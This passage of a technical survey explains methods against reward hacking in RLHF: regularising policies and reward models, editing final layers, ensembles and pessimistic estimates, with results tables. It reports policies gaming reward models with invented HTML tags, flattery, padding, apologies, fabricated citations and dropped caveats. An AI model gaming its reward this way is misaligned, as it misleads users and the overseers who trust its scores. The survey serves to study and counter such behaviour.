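| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of each method. Its advantage was largest with the judge, from which the unregularised policies learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. When the researchers repeated the 1.5B instruction experiment with newly trained reward models, gradient regularisation helped most with the weaker ones, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

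The theory is less secure than the results. It assumes that actions vary continuously, which text does not, and it needs a measure of distance between responses that nobody has defined for text. More importantly, it covers only errors that form narrow peaks in the reward. If a reward model gives every flattering answer two extra points, however the flattery is worded, then flattery is a broad plateau and gradient regularisation does not push the policy away from it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such regions, though they saw no sign of this.

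### Discounting fragile updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual updates. In GRPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and each response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a scoring error that changes the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

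Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign. The score is η · φ plus a constant, where φ is the network's representation of the response, so the advantage is A = η · (φ − φ̄), where φ̄ is the group's average representation. The smallest change to η that can flip the sign has length

Δ = |A| / ‖φ − φ̄‖.

The sign of an advantage is therefore fragile if the advantage is small or if the response is very unlike the others in its group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the change it guards against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their distances from the group's average are 2 and 10. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so the policy learns to avoid the more unusual response.

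The researchers set ε so that a chosen fraction of the updates reverse direction, 40% in one set of experiments. The rule is symmetrical, so it also makes an unusual response more likely if it scores slightly below average.

Even so, the method usually helped. The table shows win rates against human-written responses, judged by a gold reward model or, for the larger policies, GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO variant | SignCert-PO |
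|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On instruction tasks, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data, and SignCert-PO added negligible computation.

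SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the penalty alone, and its final gold score was higher than the best that ordinary training reached at any point, so stopping ordinary training early wouldn't have matched it.

The improvement for Pythia 1B would probably be smaller against a stronger baseline. Ackermann and colleagues used GRPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty and reached 62.2%, slightly more than SignCert-PO's 60.0%, on the same summarisation task with the same policy size and gold reward model. The two experiments trained their own reward models and may differ in other ways, but Ono and colleagues compared KL coefficients only up to 0.01, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap between the baseline and SignCert-PO.

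Fragility is also only a rough guide to error. Responses with a larger Δ were more likely to have an advantage of the same sign under the gold reward model, but a reward model can be wrong even when Δ is large. If it has learned from thousands of comparisons that longer answers are better, a long answer with little content may have a large advantage that no small change to the final layer would reverse. SignCert-PO would then reinforce that answer at almost full strength.

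## Regularising the reward model itself

Penalties on the policy don't correct the reward model's errors. Developers can also regularise the reward model itself, which changes its scores before they optimise a policy against it. Regularisation is meant to influence how the network generalises, because preference data don't determine its scores for unfamiliar responses. Some methods constrain the scores, some constrain the network's internal representation of a response, and others limit which features of a response can affect its score. Label smoothing and debiased losses also regularise a reward model, but they address wrong labels, and a reward model can generalise badly even from correct ones.

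### Centring the scores

The mildest regulariser fixes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. If the preferred response scores r_w and the rejected one r_l, the loss becomes

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + γ(r_w + r_l)²,

where γ is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the penalty only on their sum. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 101.2 and the Zuma answer 100.2, the penalty lowers both by the same amount until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The predicted preference stays at 73%.

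Eisenstein and colleagues needed this penalty because they combined several reward models. If one model's scores for a prompt are all near 100 and another's are near 0, the lower score always comes from the second model, whatever the first has learned. The penalty does much less for a single reward model because it shifts the scores of both responses in a pair together, so a flattering answer overrated by three points stays overrated by three points. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tried penalty weights up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default recipe.

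Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, centre whole batches of training pairs instead. Their penalty is

γ · (average score in the batch)².

"On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment" traces over-optimisation to the size (norm) of φ, the network's representation of the text. The score is η · φ, where η is the weight vector of the final layer. Once the network ranks a pair correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making φ larger, which widens the gap between the two scores. On unfamiliar text, the size of φ then varies a lot and produces extreme scores.

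It's not obvious that their penalty prevents this. Scores of 50 and −50 have the same average as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so extremes that cancel out aren't penalised. One possible explanation is that the penalty's effect on the final layer is proportional to the average representation in the batch. This discourages the final layer from rewarding whatever all responses have in common, so a larger φ no longer raises all scores.

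The penalty helped, whatever the mechanism. Hong and colleagues ranked responses with a gold reward model and measured how well other reward models reproduced the ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One standard reward model scored 0.705 on new prompts, but only 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from its training data. Models trained with the penalty did best in every test. Models whose score ignored the size of φ altogether did badly, so the size must carry some useful information. When a policy of 1.5 billion parameters was trained with the penalised reward model, its gold reward kept rising in the second half of training, whereas it stagnated with the standard one.

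RM-Bench is a benchmark that separates style from substance. In its hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the better answer does. As γ rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This pattern suggests that the reward model relied less on style, though that would not help it detect a false claim in plain prose. In another experiment, a policy trained with the penalised reward model wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the standard model, and its length-adjusted win rate was slightly higher, at 9.0% against 8.4%.

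### Bounding the scores

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), so a large error has an enormous effect. Bounding the reward limits that effect. A common choice is to replace the score with

σ(r(x, y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the response to the reference, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

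In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely responses, one was terrible but scored 2 points above the rest, and the optimal policy with λ = 0.25 returned it 75% of the time. If the reference scores the same as the ordinary responses, the bounded reward is 0.88 for the terrible response and 0.5 for the others, and with the same λ the policy returns the terrible one only 0.5% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of bounding, because σ shrinks differences near the reference to a quarter of their size, which weakens all optimisation, including the useful kind. If a developer lowered λ to 0.0625 to compensate, the policy would return the terrible response 31% of the time. Bounding reduces the odds of the terrible response by a larger factor when the error is bigger. If the terrible response scored 10 points above the rest, a policy trained on raw scores with λ = 0.25 would return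 it practically always, and one trained on the bounded reward with λ = 0.0625 would return it about 75% of the time.

A related transformation, log σ(r − r_ref), has an upper limit but no lower one. Improving a response from 4 points below the reference to 2 points below raises the transformed reward by 1.89, while going from 2 points above to 4 points above raises it by only 0.11. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid bad answers and very little incentive to increase scores that are already high.

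Both transformations are based on the assumption that a very high score is mostly error, or at least that differences between very high scores reflect little real difference in quality. When the difference between a good answer and an excellent one matters, they discard part of the signal. They also preserve the order of the scores, so they don't change which answer best-of-n selects. And they barely reduce an error of a point or two close to the reference, where the curve is steepest.

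*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied a sigmoid to the reward, with a separate threshold for each prompt, and used the result to steer the model as it generated text. With a threshold of 3, scores of 0.9 and 1 become 0.11 and 0.12, whereas a score of 5 becomes 0.88, so small random differences between poor responses mostly disappear. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward and judged the results by the reward without noise. The shaped method scored 3.31 and 3.40 in two settings, almost the same as without noise, and the unshaped method scored 3.14 and 3.31. But this noise was unrelated to quality, so the experiment doesn't show how well shaping works when the reward model favours bad answers.

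### Preserving the language model's representation

When developers replace a language model's output layer to make a reward model, the new layer starts with random weights, and training through it can distort the representation that the language model acquired in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old output layer alongside the new one, so that both read the same representation, and train on

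(1 − γ) × Bradley–Terry loss + γ × text loss.

The text loss they settled on falls as the old layer gives the preferred response a higher probability, so the representation has to remain good enough for writing text as well as scoring it.

Yang and colleagues derived their text loss by imagining a reward model trained against the policy that would best exploit it. The reward model minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could get. That maximum is λ log Z(x), which is large whenever the base policy could plausibly produce a response with a very high score. Minimising it pushes down high scores that no comparison supports. Under certain assumptions, the extra term becomes text losses on the policy. Yang and colleagues then gave the text loss its own output layer, which loosened the link between the policy and the reward model. The derivation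 therefore motivates their method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons similar to the training data and on two benchmarks that differ from it.

| Training comparisons | Method | Like training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
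| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Freezing the representation completely was worse than standard training on all three, so it does need to change somewhat.

The gains persisted under optimisation. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, the 7-billion-parameter reward model reached a gold score of 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. With PPO, gold scores for the standard reward models began to fall early in training, while those for the models with the text loss kept rising. The text loss also worked after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. The gold model and the 7-billion-parameter proxies both came from Mistral 7B, so the test would miss any errors they share.

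The benefit may also shrink as models and datasets improve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared the two training methods on the newer Gemma 2 model. The text loss raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 67.5% to 78.8% with the smaller training set, but accuracy went from 76.4% to 75.8% with the larger one.

Even with a faithful representation, a reward model's final layer can reward the wrong part of it. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs consisting of a good legal or policy answer and a version without its necessary caveats. A model from the family trained with Yang and colleagues' method chose the good answer only 21% of the time, the lowest of the eight. Its training data and base model may be partly to blame. But any decent language model can represent whether an answer is hedged,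 and a reward model built on it can still prefer unwarranted confidence.

### Squeezing out information

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, take nearly the opposite approach and make the reward model forget most of what it reads. The network compresses each response into a list of numbers S and calculates the score from S alone. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − γ · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text and Y is the rater's choice. I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is what S reveals about the rater's choice, and the second is everything else that S retains about the text. This is called an *information bottleneck*.

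Neither term is practical to calculate exactly, so the network minimises an approximation:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + γ(K_w + K_l).

For each entry of S, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, then draws the entry at random from that normal distribution. K measures how far these distributions are from a standard normal one. Each entry contributes

½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

An entry with m = 0 and s = 1 is pure noise and adds no penalty, while one with m = 2 and s = 0.5 carries information and has a penalty of 2.3 nats. If γ is 0.05, keeping such an entry for both responses adds 0.23 to the loss. Keeping it is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction enough to offset this, for example by raising the probability the model gives the rater's choice from 60% to at least 76%.

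Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of up to the same size and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With the largest proxies and no KL penalty, the gold score eventually fell when the policy was trained against a standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, whether or not a quarter of the labels were flipped. Adding a KL penalty to the standard model helped up to a coefficient of 0.001 and hurt beyond that, and no setting matched InfoRM. They also trained on the human preferences in HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's policy won 49.0% of comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 19.5%. Against an ensemble it won 43.1% and lost 23.8%, and combining InfoRM with the ensemble beat the ensemble alone by a wider margin than InfoRM did.

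The method assumes that misleading features carry little information about raters' choices. However, its objective measures relevance only by the labels. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length is informative about Y, and the objective provides no incentive to remove it. The objective might even favour length over accuracy, because length can be stored as a single number, while checking an answer's facts requires a great deal of information about the text.

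The later version, from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also restrains the policy, using distances inside the reward model. The researchers noticed that responses which GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the base policy's responses in the space of S. They measure this with the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D = √((S − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (S − μ)),

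where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of S over the base policy's responses. With only one number in S, D would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. Training subtracts a multiple of D from the reward. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording freely as long as S stays in the usual range. Developers can also monitor the share of responses so distant that fewer than 1% of ordinary ones should be, and stop training if that share climbs.

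The policy still needed to be restrained even with a better reward model. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM raised its wins to 33.9% and cut its losses to 27.1%. InfoRM alone was also slightly behind on these prompts with Llama3-8B, although it was far ahead on helpfulness with both models.

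The distance penalty depends on hacked responses looking unusual to the reward model. GPT-4 identified hacked responses using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetitive text. A subtly wrong answer in ordinary prose might show none of the listed symptoms, and could have a normal S.

### Separating irrelevant features from quality

If developers know which feature misleads the reward model, they can target it directly. This feature is usually length. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two output layers, one for length and one for quality. The model adds their scores to predict the rater's choice, while extra terms in the loss train the length score to correlate with length and the quality score not to. After training, the developers discard the length layer and optimise the policy against the quality score alone.

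If length earns half a point per 100 words, a 300-word answer with a quality score of 1 totals 2.5, and a 100-word answer with a quality score of 1.5 totals 2. The combined score therefore favours the long answer, even though the short one has the higher quality score. In ODIN's experiments, using the quality score alone gave a better trade-off between quality and length than clipping the reward or penalising length, even though those methods received more tuning. It worked with PPO and with another reinforcement learning algorithm.

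Training a quality score to have no correlation with length assumes that length has nothing to do with quality. If longer answers are often better because they are more complete, such a score can't fully reflect completeness.

*BaseReward* tried a cruder correction, dividing the score by the logarithm of the length, and found no improvement. This correction rewards length when scores are negative, since a score of −2 becomes −0.43 for a 100-word answer and −0.33 for a 400-word one. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so whether the correction penalises or rewards length is partly arbitrary.

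*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, and training collapsed. No length correction would have caught this.

Data augmentation can address many such features at once without requiring a list of them. RRM, a method from 2025, adds comparisons in which one response was written for a different prompt and therefore loses. Suppose 70% of preferred responses have headings but only 30% of rejected ones do. In 49% of the original pairs only the winner has headings, and in 9% only the loser does, so the reward model learns to score headings highly. If an equal number of pairs is added in which a rejected response beats the preferred response to some other prompt, these percentages are reversed in the new pairs. Headings then no longer predict the winner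 across the combined data.

This works for features unrelated to the prompt, but it would not remove a preference for answers that agree with an opinion the user has just expressed. Answers borrowed from other prompts seldom agree with that opinion, so the added pairs would strengthen the preference. A large network might also learn to recognise borrowed answers by their topic and still favour headings in all other cases.

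*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses RRM as a baseline for a method that adjusts the Bradley–Terry loss according to how well each response matches its prompt, as measured by a separate, frozen network. The paper reports gains of over 4% on RewardBench's hardest chat pairs for models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Crome, another 2025 method, uses a language model to rewrite answers. It trains the reward model to detect changes in qualities that ought to matter, such as accuracy, and to treat versions that differ only in incidental features as equal. Because the language model determines which features count as incidental, its mistakes carry over to the reward model.

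In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) make the narrower assumption that a paraphrase deserves about the same score as the original. They found that small changes to the input could reduce leading reward models' accuracy to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved this loss of accuracy on the same hard chat pairs, and it also helped with changes very different from paraphrases. When they used the reward model for alignment, a language model judged the resulting outputs better than those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. However, a paraphrase of a flattering answer is still flattering, so this training does not correct a reward model's preference for flattery.

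### Editing the final layer

HARVE removes a bad habit from a finished reward model without retraining it. The researchers collect pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one that looks similar but contains a specific flaw, such as fake authority or missing caveats. They keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked response, and average the change in φ from the good response to the hacked one. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. The edit then reduces the final layer's weights along all these directions:

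η_new = η − γPη,

where Pη is the part of η that lies along them. At γ = 1 the edit removes that part entirely. Suppose the final layer gives 2 points for a confident tone and 1 for citing the right statute, and confident tone is the direction to remove. At γ = 1, a confident tone earns nothing. At γ = 1.25, it *costs* half a point. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for the eight models, so every edited model penalises the features it used to reward.

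For each model, they targeted the three or four types of flaw it handled worst, with roughly 20 training pairs for each type. Average accuracy on these types rose from 62% to 86% across the eight models. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with ordinary preference data reached 70%. Accuracy on the other types fell slightly for three models, although the paper states that it improved for every model. The paper also reports gains on RM-Bench, including a rise from 44% to 65% for one model. These gains are weaker evidence of general improvement because the researchers consulted RM-Bench when they chose γ.

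The edit is based on the assumption that a few directions capture the flaw and that the reward model can score good responses without them. It can't remove a flaw unless someone has collected examples of it. The researchers also didn't optimise a policy against an edited model. φ has thousands of dimensions and the edit removes only a handful of directions, so a policy could still exploit any error that lies outside them.

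Adversarial training automates the search for such errors. Developers search for responses that the reward model scores highly but another check marks as bad, add them to the preference data as losing responses, and retrain the model. They can repeat this until the search finds few new ones. This is appealing because the added examples come from the region where optimisation causes problems. But it helps only if the search finds roughly the errors that a later policy would find, and if the check marks them as bad. Another reward model trained on the same data may well score these responses highly too.

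### Better accuracy and better policies

An improvement in the reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a regulariser will help the policy. With 400,000 comparisons, Yang and colleagues' text loss raised accuracy by about one percentage point on data like the training set, but by more than six on HHH-Alignment. Hong and colleagues' penalty improved the gold reward of the trained policy but left overall accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have rejected it. Hong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs is the best guide to the policy's performance, and that accuracy on its easy pairs is almost useless. HARVE's large gains are on hard, deliberately misleading pairs, which is encouraging, but training a policy can expose weaknesses that a fixed set of pairs doesn't cover.

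Even the experiments that optimised a policy used small models and mostly relied on a gold model or GPT-4 to judge the policy. Lambert observes that many regularisers appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next, because they served mainly to stabilise a particular experiment. The KL penalty has lasted longer. This history is a reason to test a regulariser on several base models before relying on it, as the gain that disappeared on Gemma 2 illustrates.

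### Why a regulariser can only help with errors it anticipates

A penalty on a reward model is a statement about which reward functions were plausible before anyone saw the data. The total Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices. Adding a penalty Ω to it and minimising the sum is the same as maximising

(probability of the choices) × exp(−Ω),

which is what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone whose prior is proportional to exp(−Ω). Bounded rewards and edits to the final layer don't fit this formula exactly, but they also rest on guesses about where errors lie. With plenty of relevant comparisons, the data can overrule a bad guess. For responses unlike any that raters compared, the guess largely determines the score.

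In the earlier example, no training comparison included invented citations, so the reward model's weight on them, η₂, stayed at its initial 0.3. Adding γη₂² to the loss would bring that weight to zero for any positive γ, however small, because none of the comparisons depend on it. This would remove the incentive to invent citations, although the right weight is presumably negative.

Now suppose η₂ is instead the weight on corrections of the user's mistaken assumptions. Raters would have valued these corrections but never saw any, and the initial weight of 0.3 happened to be about right. The same penalty would reduce it to zero, and the policy would lose its incentive to correct anyone. The preference data contain no information about η₂ in either case, so developers would need new comparisons, or knowledge from elsewhere, to tell whether the penalty had removed an error or created one.

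## Combining several reward models and penalising their disagreement

Preference data leave many scores undetermined, and a regulariser fills them in by assumption. Developers can find some of these scores by training an *ensemble* of reward models that all fit the same data and looking at where the models disagree.

In the earlier example, no training comparison included invented citations, so the reward model's weight on them kept its initial value of 0.3. Suppose developers train five models from different random starting points, and the weights end up at 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The models agree about every comparison in the dataset, but ten invented citations add 3 points to a response's score in one model and subtract 4 in another. The average effect is zero, so optimising a policy against the average score would not reward invented citations, and penalising disagreement would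 discourage them, even if the developers had not anticipated the problem.

### Rules for combining the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining several scores into one: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus c times the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. Each of these rules can rank a different response highest. In this example, five models score four responses, and c is 0.5.

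| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 2.6 | 2 | 0 | −1.32 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 1, −1 | 1.8 | 3 | −1 | 0.52 |
| C | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 1.28 |

The mean selects A because of a single score of 8. The median is unaffected by that score, but it is also unaffected by the two low scores for B. The minimum selects C, which no model scores very high or very low, and the variance rule selects D. All of these rules except the mean need centred scores.

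The mean works well when few of the models share an error. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated fabrications by 3 points, and the optimal policy for λ = 0.25 fabricated 52% of the time. If only one model in an ensemble of five made this error, the mean would overrate fabrications by 0.6 points and the policy would fabricate less than 0.01% of the time. With three such models it would fabricate 0.9% of the time, and with four, 9%. The minimum would give fabrications their correct score of −1 as long as at least one model got them right.

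Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of these rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores, at a cost of b times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The adversary can bring the combined score of k models down to

−b · log[(e^(−r₁/b) + … + e^(−r_k/b)) / k].

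This is the mean when b is very large and becomes the minimum as b approaches zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, and exactly that if the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed.

The approximation can be very inaccurate. When c = 0.5, which corresponds to b = 1, the exact formula gives A a score of 1.12, but the variance rule gives it −1.32, lower than any of the five models' scores. The rule penalises A heavily for the score of 8, although one very high score is no evidence that the other four are too high. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

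### Five models that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using open models and ensembles of reward models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five models in each ensemble had the same training data and settings, and differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

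The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were flipped. With flipped labels, using the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimisation, while using the minimum or penalising variance did not.

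These gains look smaller when measured by win rate. With flipped labels, the gold model preferred the ensemble's choice to a single model's choice about 58% of the time, with almost no difference between the three rules, so over-optimisation with the mean did little harm by this measure. Ensembles of larger reward models, with 1.3 billion parameters, had win rates of 72% with the mean and 74% with the variance rule.

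The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With flipped labels and the smallest (7-million-parameter) reward models, PPO policies trained on the mean won only 51% of comparisons with policies trained on a single model, against 58% for the minimum and 59% for the variance rule. Neither the minimum nor the variance rule eliminated over-optimisation on its own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it for the 44-million-parameter models without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly limited how much the policy improved.

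Disagreement within the ensemble helps to explain this. With flipped labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. Optimising the mean apparently led the policy towards responses that only some of the models scored highly.

Coste and colleagues found that four models were noticeably better than three, while a fifth added little. Among the single models, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not over-optimise under best-of-n, but others with lower losses did. A developer who picked one model by its held-out loss could therefore have picked a bad one, which is a practical reason to use all five.

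A few sample answers are less encouraging. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. Policies trained with the minimum rule and the variance rule repeated themselves less, but gave the airport's distance from the city as 43 and 70 miles, respectively, when it is about 14.

### Models with different pretraining

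Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles accurately. People provided the labels for the first two tasks.

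The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, the average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed and 57% if it was the same, compared with 6% for random choices.

This may matter, because the scores suggest that the summaries weren't equally good. Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 points on the reward model used to choose them. The gain was 1.96 points on other reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 on those with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one model and its pretraining.

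The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. They used a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, to measure how often the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one. It won 85.3% of the time with single models, 87.3% with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Both ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was generally worse, although the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models.

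Giving the ensemble's members different pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries. Both kinds of ensemble use the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward model size | KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220M | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
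| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

At 770 million parameters, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made policies worse if they were trained on a single reward model or on an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining. Policies trained on an ensemble whose members had different pretraining kept improving. At 220 million parameters, policies over-optimised every kind of reward model.

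The T5 judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. Its verdicts also favoured the ensembles' responses, but showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's scores did.

Some flaws persisted whichever ensemble was used. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the preference data, but roughly 50% of responses after training on an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. Reddit summaries doubled in length and contained much longer passages copied from the original post. News summaries, which the reward models scored for accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with very little information is unlikely to contain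 a mistake, and all the reward models scored such summaries highly.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. The types of ensemble used can't explain this disagreement, because Coste and colleagues used only ensembles of models with the same pretraining, which the later study found to be the weaker kind.

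The labels are a more likely explanation. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct. Some labels were flipped at random, and the resulting errors probably varied from model to model. Combining scores works best on errors of this kind. Human labels also contain biases that every model can learn, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

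Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and measured specific habits that a gold score can miss. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly until it stopped improving, while most of Coste and colleagues' runs lasted 3,000. This difference probably matters less, since Coste and colleagues' ensembles stayed stable in one 10,000-step experiment.

In each study, ensembles usually did better than a single model. The studies' conclusions about the cautious rules differ but are compatible, because these rules help most when the models are small and their errors vary widely, and Coste and colleagues mostly used reward models far smaller than any in the later study.

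### Optimising a cautious estimate

Penalising disagreement is a form of *pessimism*, which means optimising a value that the true reward probably exceeds, instead of the best estimate. Suppose raters preferred response A to response B in 75 out of 100 comparisons, and preferred response C to B in the only comparison between them. Bradley–Terry training puts A 1.1 points above B. Nothing in the data limits C's lead over B, so C gets the highest score. A pessimistic method instead compares the lowest plausible scores. At 95% confidence, people prefer A to B at least about two-thirds of the time, so A is at least 0.7 points better than B. The single comparison shows only that people prefer C to B at least 5% of the time, so C could be 2.9 points worse than B, and the method chooses A.

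Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this approach for reward models with a fixed representation φ and a final layer η. Their lower bound for a policy's average reward is

η · v − f · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Here v is the average representation of the policy's responses minus a reference vector. Σ measures how much the representations of compared responses differed in each direction, and f shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The penalty is large when the policy's responses differ from the reference in directions where the compared responses differed little.

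They proved that the pessimistic policy approaches the best policy as the data grow, if the comparisons cover the best policy's responses well. They also constructed a case with four responses in which choosing the highest ordinary score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons there are. In this case, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero.

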